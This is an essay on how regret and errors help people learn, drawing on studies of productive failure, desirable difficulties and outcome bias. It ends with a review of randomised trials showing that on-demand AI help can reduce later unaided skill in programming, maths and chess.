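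Children can feel regret without foreseeing it. O'Connor and colleagues describe a game in which a child has won a medium-sized prize and one unopened box holds either a large prize or nothing. A child who foresees regret will hope that the box is empty. Only 44% of nine- and ten-year-olds hoped so, and younger children rarely did. The six-year-olds who switched boxes were therefore probably learning from regret they had felt, without foreseeing more.

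An adult with a protective assistant could lose some of both. Suppose that without help, a purchase would overdraw the man's account with probability $p$, and that he would then feel regret of strength $R$. If he expects the assistant to rescue him a fraction $s$ of the time, his anticipated regret is roughly

$$(1-s)\,p\,R$$

If a man buying shoes has a 40% chance of overdrawing his account, and an overdraft would cause him 10 units of regret, he expects 4 units of regret without the assistant. With an assistant that catches 95% of overdrafts, he expects only 0.2 units and has little reason to check his balance before he buys the shoes.

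This is reasonable while he has the assistant, just as people with good insurance are usually right to worry less. When he changes banks, $s$ drops to zero, and his anticipated regret should return at once if he knows $p$. But after a year in which the assistant silently prevented overdrafts, he may think that his spending almost never overdraws the account. Explained warnings would have kept his estimate of $p$ roughly accurate even while $s$ was high. All of this is inference from the theory, because none of these experiments gave participants someone to rescue them.

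The man could also stop feeling that the choices are his. Coricelli and colleagues included rounds in which a computer picked the wheel and the participant just pressed the matching button. Heart rates were lower in these rounds. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, differed between wins and losses only when participants had chosen for themselves, although the points counted either way. The researchers didn't test whether participants learned less from the computer's choices, so this is only a hint that people pay less attention to results when something else is choosing.

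### A good bet that loses

In the children's game, the box that was better on Monday was still better on Tuesday, so everyone who regretted their choice had a reason to change it. In ordinary life, the better option does not always stay the same. Roese and Epstude (2017) return to the functional theory and acknowledge two challenges to it: many counterfactuals may not take a form that helps people pursue goals, and their effects on behaviour may be mostly harmful.

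Regret can mislead when a good choice turns out badly. Suppose someone offers you a choice between two bets on one roll of a die. Bet A pays $5,000 if the die lands on 1 to 5, and bet B pays $5,000 if it lands on 6. Bet A is worth about $4,167 on average and bet B about $833, so you take A. The die lands on 6. All the conditions for regret are met, because you made the choice, got nothing, and would have won $5,000 with B. Yet A was the correct choice, and it would be correct again if you were offered the same bets.

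Suppose you play many times and let regret decide, switching bets after every loss. When you hold bet A, you lose and switch one time in six. When you hold bet B, you lose and switch five times in six. Over a long game you will hold A five-sixths of the time, and your average winnings per roll will be

$$\frac{5}{6}\times \$4{,}167 + \frac{1}{6}\times \$833 \approx \$3{,}611$$

This is about $556 a roll less than you would get by ignoring your regret and staying with A. But someone who didn't know the odds, picked a bet at random and never changed it would average $2,500. Switching after every regret is therefore a reasonable rule if you don't know which bet is better, but it costs you money if you do.

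People make the same error when they judge others. Psychologists call it outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the person deciding couldn't have known. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), participants read about medical decisions and gambles, including the odds, and rated the thinking behind each decision. They rated the same decision higher when it had ended well.

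Bad choices that turn out well matter more for the assistant than good choices that turn out badly. A driver who reads a text message on the motorway and arrives safely has nothing to regret, so he won't learn from the mistake unless he is unusually reflective. When an assistant silently prevents the consequences of a user's mistakes, every mistake looks like this one. Suppose a man buys shoes he can't afford, and the assistant moves some money so that the purchase turns out fine. If he judges his decisions by their outcomes, as most people partly do, he will conclude that he is good with money.

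### Regret that comes too early

Regret may also mislead people who don't yet know much about their options. Petrova and colleagues tested this with 176 people, in the only experiment here that randomly assigned people to think about regret and then measured how well they learned. Participants made 60 picks, each from one of three fruit trees. The trees gave ripe fruit 70%, 50% and 20% of the time, and participants had to find out which was which. They never saw what the other trees would have given. After every rotten fruit in the first 30 picks, one group had to say how much they regretted their choice. A second group did this in the last 30 picks, and a third was never asked.

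The researchers scored each person by adding up the true chances of ripe fruit for all the trees they picked. A perfect score was 42. The early group scored about 1.6 points lower than the group without questions (95% interval 0.3 to 2.9). The late group scored about 0.7 points lower, but the interval included zero. Petrova and colleagues had predicted that late regret would help, but found no sign that it did.

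Their explanation is that regretful people imagine that another tree would have given ripe fruit, and then treat the imagined fruit as partly real. In their model, a person keeps two running totals for each tree, $\alpha$ for ripe fruit and $\beta$ for rotten, both starting at 1. The estimated chance of ripe fruit is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so every tree starts at 0.5. After a rotten fruit:

- the chosen tree's $\beta$ rises by 1
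- each other tree's $\alpha$ rises by $\omega$, the weight the person gives to imagined fruit.

Suppose $\omega$ is 0.5 and the first pick, from the best tree, is rotten. The estimate for that tree falls to 1/3, or 0.33, and the estimate for each of the other two rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, although nobody has picked from them. A rotten fruit lowers the estimate much less after many picks. Someone who had already picked from the best tree 30 times and found 21 ripe fruits would rate it at 0.69, and another rotten one would lower that only to 0.67.

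The model with imagined fruit fitted people's choices better than a model without it for 74 of the 120 people in the two regret groups. People with a higher $\omega$ tended to report more regret and to choose worse trees. These are correlations, unlike the effect of the early questions. The questions may also have done some of the harm by interrupting people. The whole game took about five minutes.

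Regret was of some use as a signal, because people had some sense of which choices deserved it. The results imply that they reported about 14 points less regret, on a 100-point scale, after picking the best tree than after picking the worst. Early on, though, they would have done better to pay less attention to their regret.

### The hot stove and the wicked environment

After a bad experience with something, a person may stop trying it. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and will never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold. People correct a first impression that is too good because they go back and try the thing again, but an impression that is too bad keeps them away, so they never find out it was wrong.

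If 100 people each try a new café where 70% of the meals are good, on average 30 of them will have a bad first meal. Suppose those 30 never return and go on believing the café is always bad, while the other 70 keep going and eventually learn that 70% of its meals are good. The average estimate across all 100 people is then 49%, even though everyone responded to real evidence. Denrell and March show that learners who repeat whatever has worked so far come to avoid risky and unfamiliar options in this way, and that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, so it helps here to be a little insensitive to regret.

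This counts against the worry about protective assistants. If an assistant steers someone away from a bad first experience, that person may keep exploring and end up knowing more. It could also tell the 30 people what later customers thought of the café, which would correct their impression without risking another bad lunch. But an assistant that learned to spare people regret could also tell them never to go back, and they would never find out that the advice was wrong.

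Whether experience teaches the right lesson depends a good deal on the setting. Researchers now use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind learning environments, where feedback accurately reflects how good a judgement was, and wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Hogarth retells the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues, and went from one to the next without washing his hands. He was infecting them, so his predictions kept coming true and he saw nothing that would make him regret what he was doing.

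A current account is a fairly kind environment for learning. The fee arrives soon after the mistake, the customer can usually trace it to a particular payment, and nearly the same problem comes up again next month. Choosing a career or a partner is much less kind, because feedback takes years, many causes are mixed together, and nobody sees how the other choice would have gone. An assistant that silently prevents overdrafts makes the account a wicked environment, because the balance stays positive whatever the man does. It may therefore remove regret that would have taught him something true. Regrets it removes in an environment that was already wicked would have taught him less.

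### Regret that goes round in circles

Sometimes people feel regret but never reach a conclusion they can use. They keep replaying the bad outcome and the better alternative, and blaming themselves. *Repetitive Regret, Depression, and Anxiety* (Roese, Epstude and colleagues, 2009) reported a telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans, in which regret was associated with symptoms of both depression and anxiety. Regret combined with repetitive thinking was an especially strong predictor of general distress, the unhappiness that the two conditions share.

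A survey like this can't show which came first, since depression may well make people dwell on their regrets, and a painful regret may well make someone depressed. Either way, more regret doesn't always lead to more learning. For a person who already knows what went wrong, or who will never face the choice again, another hour of regret probably adds only misery. Sparing them that hour would benefit them and should do little to hinder self-correction.

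Other people do reach a conclusion, but a bad one. *For Better and For Worse*, a study of frequent gamblers, reports that they use both upward and downward counterfactuals to justify more gambling. A gambler might think "If only I had stayed for one more round" or "at least I didn't lose everything". Each thought is a specific conclusion with a clear plan attached, so the content-specific route still works, but it leads to more gambling.

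### Failures that people ignore

The bad outcomes described so far caught the person's attention, but often they don't. In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach gave people questions with two possible answers and told them whether they had picked the right one. Because there were only two answers, either response revealed the correct one. Yet in a later test, people had learned less from hearing that they were wrong. This held across five studies, including when the researchers paid people for learning. Those who had failed also remembered fewer of the answers they had chosen.

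Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-image. To test this, they had participants watch someone else answer questions. Participants learned as much from another person's failures as from their successes, so the information in a failure was evidently easy enough to use when the failure was someone else's.

These randomised experiments show the effect of feedback about failure, but they didn't measure regret, and a wrong answer in a short quiz has little consequence. A person whose card fails in front of a queue may find it harder to ignore the failure. The people who tuned out may also have been the ones who felt no regret, in which case regret might determine whether people learn from a failure. The children who switched boxes unprompted would fit that explanation.

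Even so, the finding weakens the claim that people need regret to learn. Participants learned well from success and from strangers' mistakes, and neither requires anyone to regret a choice of their own. The finding probably also means that a protective assistant does less harm to learning, because some of the failures it prevents would have taught the user nothing. If the man at the till tends to blame the card machine and forget about it, the assistant had been sparing him little more than embarrassment. He might learn more from a colleague's story about her rent going out four days before payday, and he could hear it with the assistant still switched on.

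## Why errors and difficulty can help people learn

Teachers, sports coaches and psychologists have long studied what people learn from mistakes, mostly without mentioning regret. They distinguish performance from learning. Performance is how well someone does a task during or just after practice, while learning is a lasting change that shows up weeks later or in a new setting. The man with the overdraft assistant performs perfectly for a year, since every bill gets paid, but you can't tell from his bank statements whether he has learned to manage his money.

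Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of experiments in which people's performance during practice did not match how much they learned. Often, the conditions that led to the most errors in practice also led to the most learning. People can also learn without showing it. In one of the paper's examples, someone new to a city takes the bus to work and gradually learns the route, but nobody can tell until she has to drive. The opposite case, in which some kinds of training let people improve quickly and then forget most of it, matters more for an assistant. Bjork (1999) warned that learners can be misled by how well they do during training.

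### Guidance that helps only while it lasts

The closest parallel to silent prevention comes from research on movement. In an experiment Baker published in 1968, people learned to follow a moving target with a joystick. Another person physically guided some of them through the movements, while others practiced alone and others only watched. According to Soderstrom and Bjork, the guided group did better than the unguided group in training and on tests soon afterwards, but six weeks later it did worse, and no better than those who had only watched.

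They also describe a study of cricketers who practised bowling in a harness that restricted their movements. The harness improved their technique at first, but in the long run they had learned no more than bowlers who trained without it.

*Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter that mainly concerned feedback on movements, offered an explanation. Frequent outside feedback steers a learner towards the right movement, but the learner comes to depend on it and pays less attention to their own sensations. A golfer whose coach comments on every swing has little reason to notice for herself when a swing feels wrong.

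Guiding a learner's joystick resembles silent prevention because it stops the error without telling the learner what it was. But people learn movements largely by feel, and they may learn facts about rent dates differently. The man's assistant also steps in after he has decided to spend, whereas the person guiding the joystick did much of the moving.

### Making practice harder

Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder or more error-prone but improve later memory or transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a different problem. A great deal of evidence supports three of them.

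Spacing means spreading practice out over time. In one study, high-school students learned French vocabulary either for 30 minutes on one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The groups did equally well on a test straight after their last session, but the three-day group remembered more a week later.

Interleaving means mixing different kinds of problem. Students learning to calculate the volumes of four shapes solved more practice problems when they finished one shape before starting the next. A week later, students who had practised the shapes in a mixed order did better, probably because they had also practised choosing the right formula.

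Self-testing means trying to recall something instead of reading it again. In a 1978 experiment by Thompson, Wenger and Bartling, some people studied material repeatedly, while others spent more of their time trying to recall it. They remembered the following shares of it:

| | After 5 minutes | After 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated study | 50% | 23% |
| Repeated testing | 28% | 25% |

In one experiment, repeated study looked nearly twice as effective as self-testing after five minutes, but two days later the people who had tested themselves were ahead by two percentage points. They had forgotten about a tenth of what they could recall at first, while those who had studied repeatedly had forgotten more than half. Wheeler, Ewers and Buonanno (2003) later ran an experiment with a list of 40 words. People who had studied the list five times could recall about 75% less after a week than after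 five minutes. For people who had studied it once and then taken four recall tests, the drop was about 30%.

In these experiments the effort may matter more than the errors, since self-testing helps people remember the things they recalled correctly. But wrong guesses can help too. Soderstrom and Bjork describe studies in which people saw a word, such as "whale", and guessed the word paired with it, "mammal". Nearly everyone guessed something else, such as "ocean" or "big". After seeing the right answer, they remembered it better than if they had just read the pair.

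### Why learners prefer the easier method

Students often think the easier methods are better. When McCabe (2011) asked undergraduates to compare spaced study with massed study (studying all at once), 93% said massed study was more effective. In another survey, 84% of students listed rereading among their study methods, and only 11% mentioned practising recall.

This affects how long people study as well as how they study. Bjork and Yan (2014) point out that learners often misjudge when they know something well enough to stop. Soderstrom and Bjork report a survey of 472 college students in which 64% said they didn't return to material once they felt they had mastered it. AI tutoring may not correct such judgements. *How does AI affect how we learn?* (Stone, 2025) describes students who wrongly believed that reviewing with a tutor bot had improved their results.

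Suppose a company trains a language tutor on users' ratings at the end of each lesson. Users will probably prefer a tutor that drills one kind of sentence until they get it right every time, because they can see themselves improving. They will make more mistakes with a tutor that mixes different kinds of sentences, and they may blame the tutor, even if they would remember more a month later.

A rating collected after a month might not reveal the problem either. Someone who has forgotten most of her Spanish by then doesn't know how much she would have remembered with the other tutor, so she might regret not studying longer and choose more of the same drills. Her reported regret would then support the less effective method.

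These surveys asked students what they thought of study methods, so they don't show how people would rate a real tutor. McCabe also found that a course on how people learn reduced the mistaken beliefs. Even so, a developer who wants to know which tutor teaches more Spanish would do better to test users a month later than to ask them.

### Productive failure in a classroom

The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed a teaching method called productive failure, in which pupils try to solve a problem before anyone teaches them how. They nearly always fail, and then the teacher explains the solution. Kapur and Bielaczyc tried it with 74 boys aged 14 and 15 in two classes at a Singapore school (*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, 2011). None of them yet knew about standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is.

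One class worked in groups of three to invent a formula that would show which of three football strikers was the most consistent, given the goals each had scored in each of 20 seasons. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) includes a version of the problem in which each striker averages 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19. Pupils who compare averages, or best and worst seasons, therefore find no difference and have to try something else.

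In two lessons, without help, each group came up with about seven measures, and none found the standard deviation. One idea was to add up the changes from each season to the next. Applied to the goals that Kapur and Roll print, this idea and the standard deviation give different pictures:

| | Arwen | Backhand | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals per season | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Average change between seasons | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
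| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Both measures make Backhand the most consistent, but the pupils' measure makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right. It does so because it depends on the order of the seasons. If Arwen had scored the same 20 totals in ascending order, his average change would have been only about 0.5 goals. The standard deviation compares each season with the player's own average, so the order makes no difference:

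$$SD = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of goals in season $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the player's average, and $n$ is the number of seasons.

In the next two lessons, the teacher compared the groups' measures and then taught the class the standard deviation. The second class also had four lessons with the same teacher, but learned the formula first, saw it applied to examples, and then practised using it. These pupils also had homework, while the first class had none and solved fewer problems overall.

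Both classes then took a test in which each type of question was worth 10 points. They did equally well at calculating a standard deviation, averaging 8.7 points. On questions about comparing sets of data, the class that had failed first scored 7.4 and the other class 6.0. The largest difference was on questions about evaluating flawed measures, where the scores were 6.1 and 3.0.

### What made the failure productive?

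The two classes differed most on questions that suited the first class. One of these was about a measure that depends on the order of the data. The first class had spent two lessons inventing flawed measures, while the second had worked only with the correct one. The first class might have done just as well if someone had shown them flawed measures instead of having them invent their own.

Kapur and Bielaczyc tested this with two more classes. One class invented its own measures, while the other spent the same time evaluating seven measures that earlier pupils had invented, rewritten as clear worked examples. Both classes then had the same teaching. On the questions about flawed measures, the class that had invented its own scored 4.8 and the other class scored 3.4.

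Another experiment compared productive failure with teaching that directly explained ten important features of the standard deviation, such as why the differences have to be positive. Pupils who had tried to solve the problem first still did better on the questions about flawed measures, but no longer on the other types. The explanations therefore provided most of the benefit of the failed attempts. An assistant that explains its warnings may likewise teach users a good deal, and more if they have already tried to solve the problem.

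Help during the attempt seems to add little to learning. Kapur (2015), in *Learning from Productive Failure*, describes a study of 109 younger pupils in which some received hints and questions from the teacher while they worked on the problem. The pupils who received this help later did worse than those who had worked without it. Loibl and Rummel (2013) found in a similar study that guided pupils produced better solutions but learned no more from the lesson that followed.

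These results seem to conflict with Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's finding that people learn poorly from their own failures and well from other people's. One possible reason is that participants in Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's research were told they were wrong, while Kapur's pupils weren't told whether they were right as they worked. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to say that struggle is normal and that any answer a pupil can explain is a good one, which probably makes it easier for pupils to look at their own mistakes.

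Most of these comparisons used whole classes, so one class may have been stronger or more interested than the other. Kapur's *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014) reports two randomised studies. Again, students who tried first understood the idea better and applied it better to new problems, while both groups were good at the calculations. It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. In another of Kapur's studies, with 133 pupils, the test came only a day after the last lesson.

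FORRT's *Productive failure in mathematical problem solving*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one successful replication of an early experiment by Kapur. Kapur ran the replication himself, but he cites several independent groups that have found benefits from letting students try solving problems before they are taught how.

Kapur and Roll also summarise a 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur, which statistically combined 166 comparisons from many studies, with more than 12,000 participants in total. Students who tried to solve problems before being taught scored on average 0.36 standard deviations higher on understanding and transfer than students taught first (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average student who tried first would score higher than about 64% of those taught first.

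The benefit depended on several conditions:

- **Design.** The effect reached 0.58 when lessons followed the principles of productive failure closely.
- **Age.** Pupils aged about 7 to 11 did slightly better when the teaching came first.
- **Subject.** Most of the evidence concerns mathematics and science. Teaching first worked slightly better for general skills, such as planning a fair experiment.
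- **Type of knowledge.** The order made almost no difference to how well students carried out procedures.

The result for design deserves some caution because much of the evidence on lessons that followed the design most closely comes from studies that didn't randomise students. Randomised comparisons met an average of 32% of the researchers' checklist of design features, and the others met 77%. Sinha and Kapur also estimated an effect of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But their method uses only statistically significant results and can overestimate the average when effects differ between studies, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

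### Confident mistakes and training that encourages errors

In *Errors Committed With High Confidence Are Hypercorrected* (2001), Butterfield and Metcalfe found that people were more likely to correct mistakes they had felt sure about than mistakes they had been less sure about, though one might expect the reverse. They asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, told them the correct answers, and tested them again.

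Surprise probably explains part of this. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia pays attention on hearing that it is Canberra, while someone who was guessing may hardly notice. People also tend to be confident about subjects they know something about, and that knowledge makes a correction easier to remember. If the man with the overdraft assistant is certain that his salary arrives before his rent is due, he might be particularly likely to remember a message telling him otherwise, but he will stay certain if the assistant prevents the overdraft without telling him.

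Trainers can also encourage mistakes. In error management training, which they often use to teach adults new software, they give learners little step-by-step instruction and tell them to expect errors and learn from them. Comparison groups typically follow detailed instructions that prevent errors. Keith and Frese's 2008 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, found that people who received error management training did better on average. The benefit was larger after training than during it, and larger on tasks unlike those in the training than on similar ones.

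This suggests that the value of making errors depends on what a person will face later. If the man's income and bills never change, fixed instructions may be enough. But if he becomes self-employed and his income starts to vary, he will need to recognise new problems himself, so practice with errors may be worth more.

### When difficulty wastes effort

Many educational psychologists object to letting beginners struggle. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) argue that teachers should show learners explicitly what to do with new material. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so a beginner who is searching for a solution may have no capacity left to understand it.

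Good evidence supports part of this. Klahr and Nigam (2004) compared children who were taught how to design a fair science experiment with children who tried to discover it alone. The children who were taught did better at designing experiments and at using that skill to judge other experiments. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* cites many studies in which students learned from worked examples, which show every step of a solution, and notes that beginners benefit most. However, the experiment it reports did not find that students with more and less prior knowledge benefited from different materials.

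Kapur agrees that discovery alone rarely works. His pupils didn't come up with the standard deviation in two lessons, and they might not have done so with more time. Their failure was useful because a teacher then explained the solution and compared it with their attempts.

Without such a correction, people can learn the mistake. Roediger and Marsh (2005) found that students who took a multiple-choice test without feedback sometimes answered a later test with wrong options they had read on the first. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found that after a week, people still did well at correcting mistakes they had made confidently, but when they forgot the correction, they tended to repeat their original mistake.

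Some difficulties don't help people learn anything worthwhile. If the man spends an hour on hold to find out why his bank charged him, he learns nothing from the wait about when his rent is due. He also learns no more from a confusing fee statement than from a clear one, and an assistant that put the statement into plain language would remove the difficulty and keep the useful information.

Koedinger and Aleven (2007) call the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma". Too much help leaves students with nothing to work out, while too little can leave them stuck or practising the wrong method. They studied the dilemma with Cognitive Tutors, computer programs that give students problems and respond as they work.

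A moderate amount of difficulty is often best for learning. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a study by Wood and Middleton in which adults taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the next step. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to copy it, an approach that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

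*Assistance dilemma*, a page from the learning research centre LearnLab, argues that the best amount of help depends on what the student is supposed to learn and already knows. An everyday assistant has the further problem that many users don't want to learn anything. Someone who asks for a translation of a French menu while waiting to order probably just wants to choose a meal and wouldn't welcome a quiz on French verbs, but someone moving to Lyon next month might ask for the same translation and be glad of the quiz.

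### What a useful mistake requires

To learn from a mistake, a person generally needs to make a real attempt, be able to tell that something went wrong, and receive a correction they can use. People can also learn without making mistakes. The pupils who were taught the formula first, for example, scored 8.7 for calculation.

The classes that invented their own measures learned more than the class that studied other people's, which suggests that attempting a solution helps. The effect of detecting errors is harder to isolate, but Kapur and Roll say that a good problem should let pupils judge their own solutions without a teacher. For example, a pupil whose formula ranks an obviously erratic striker as the most consistent can see that something is wrong. Sinha and Kapur suggest that attempting a problem first works less well for general skills because students often can't tell which of their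 actions failed.

The man who pays for a holiday while the overdraft assistant is on has tried to manage his money. The assistant then moves his savings, so he can't detect his mistake and receives no correction. A warning with an explanation would let him detect the mistake and give him the correction. If the assistant had planned his spending from the start, he would not have made the attempt, and he would learn less from a warning.

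None of these conditions includes an unpleasant feeling. In Kapur and Bielaczyc's first experiment, pupils who failed for two lessons reported being about as engaged as pupils who were taught first, with ratings of 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5. Kapur and Roll say that problems should challenge pupils without frustrating them, although they expect some frustration anyway. Error management trainers go further and try to keep learners calm about their mistakes. Keith and Frese found in 2005 that learners' control of their emotions helped explain why this training worked, which suggests that distress may hinder learning.

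However, teachers and trainers bring learners back to a mistake and explain it, even if the learners wouldn't have thought about it again. In ordinary life, often nobody does this. When the man's card fails at the supermarket, his embarrassment may be the only thing that makes him look at his account that evening. The feeling may matter most to people who, like the children who switched boxes unprompted, have nobody to bring them back to a mistake.

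## What trials show about AI help and unaided skill

The last part of the worry about protective assistants was that people who rely on them become worse at correcting themselves. Researchers have run randomised trials with programmers, school pupils, chess players and volunteers recruited online to test how well people perform alone after AI help. People who could get answers from the AI usually did worse alone afterwards, though some kinds of help did little or no harm.

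No developer had trained these assistants to minimise regret, and most of them gave answers on request. The trials can therefore show what people lose when a machine does part of their work, but not how often an assistant trained to minimise regret would take over that work.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then code that retrieved records and handled any that were missing. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. The other half could only read the instructions and search the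 web. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for such a short session. The assistant didn't make people reliably faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

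The programmers with the assistant also ran into fewer errors while working, a median of one compared with three for those without it. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a function to finish. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. These questions are the closest any of the trials came to measuring self-correction, although the faults were in the quiz's code and not the programmers' own.

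Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they met errors and fixed them alone. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because they randomised the assistant, which changed how many errors people met, how much code they wrote, and how carefully they read the instructions. To test it directly, researchers would have to randomise the errors, perhaps by giving two groups the same assistant and letting only one group run into problems.

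The assistant also affected some people much more than others. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the assistant's 26 users by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
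| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who mostly left the thinking to the assistant averaged about 33%. The 12 who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69%, which is probably close to what the programmers without AI scored. So using an assistant need not reduce learning much. However, participants chose how to use it, and those who asked how the library worked might have learned more anyway.

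### A tutor that withholds answers

A trial in schools avoided this problem by randomising the kind of help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave high-school pupils access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Some used a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT. Others used a tutoring version, prepared with input from teachers, which gave hints and avoided giving the answer. A control group had textbooks and other ordinary materials. The material made up about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

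During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot earned grades 48% higher than the control group's, and those with the tutoring version earned 127% higher. When Bastani and colleagues then took the AI away, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutoring version largely prevented this loss.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports, however, that pupils who had used the tutoring version only matched the control group in the exam, despite much better grades in practice. Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple prompts, so a better tutor might do more.

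The trial is good evidence that the form of help matters, because pupils were randomly assigned to a tutoring version that gave hints or a version that could give answers. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the hints, since only the tutoring version had the teachers' input.

### Chess players with a button

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025) reports a longer experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, the last two of whom had worked on the school trial. It changed just one feature of the help. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), 216 chess club members trained online at home for 12 weeks. All had at least a year's training, and about half were 18 or younger. The help came from a chess platform the researchers had built, not a general chatbot.

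According to the study's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against a chess engine that matched their level. At important moments, the platform told players that the position had a best move but didn't say what it was. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. Half the players also had a button that revealed the best move and the idea behind it whenever they pressed it. This "on demand" help was the only difference between the groups.

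After 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. Tests some weeks later still showed a gap, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis describes how this happened. In the first week, players pressed the button that revealed the best move about five times per game, and by the twelfth they pressed it about 11 times. At first they did better in training games than players without it, who later caught up. Help harmed learning when the position was difficult but within the player's reach, and made little difference when it was trivial or far beyond the player's ability. More skilled players overused the button too. Players who already spent more hours a week on chess were harmed less, but they still learned less than similar players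 without the button.

Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, so less practice may explain some of the difference in learning. An assistant that people enjoyed more might not have this effect.

The alerts both groups received are quite similar to explained warnings. They flagged a moment when a mistake was likely, left the player to choose, and then corrected the player with a reason. An assistant for a bank account could similarly tell a customer that his next payment needed some thought and, if he still got it wrong, show him why. We can't tell from the experiment how much players learned from the alerts, because it had no randomised group without them. Glessmer reports that players in both groups improved more than club members who hadn't joined the study, but people who volunteer for 12 weeks of training may improve faster anyway.

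### Giving up when the assistant is gone

An assistant might also make people less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). Some participants, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a panel beside the problems. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the panel disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem and lost nothing by getting one wrong.

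In two of the experiments the problems were fractions, such as $(5/6 - 1/4) \times (3/5 + 1/10)$. In the other, participants read short texts and answered questions from practice papers for the SAT, an American university entrance test. These were the results on the last three problems:

| Problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
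| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying from GPT-5. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it, which made the group without AI look more able. In the second experiment, they used an easy test at the start to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case the sudden change on the screen put people off. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping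 no longer was.

The figures also suggest that people who had used AI did worse only partly because they gave up more often. In the second experiment, their solve rate was 6 points lower and their skip rate 3 points higher. Even if they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, half of the gap in solve rates would remain, made up of problems they tried and got wrong.

In the same experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on the opening test, which suggests but does not prove that asking for hints protected people.

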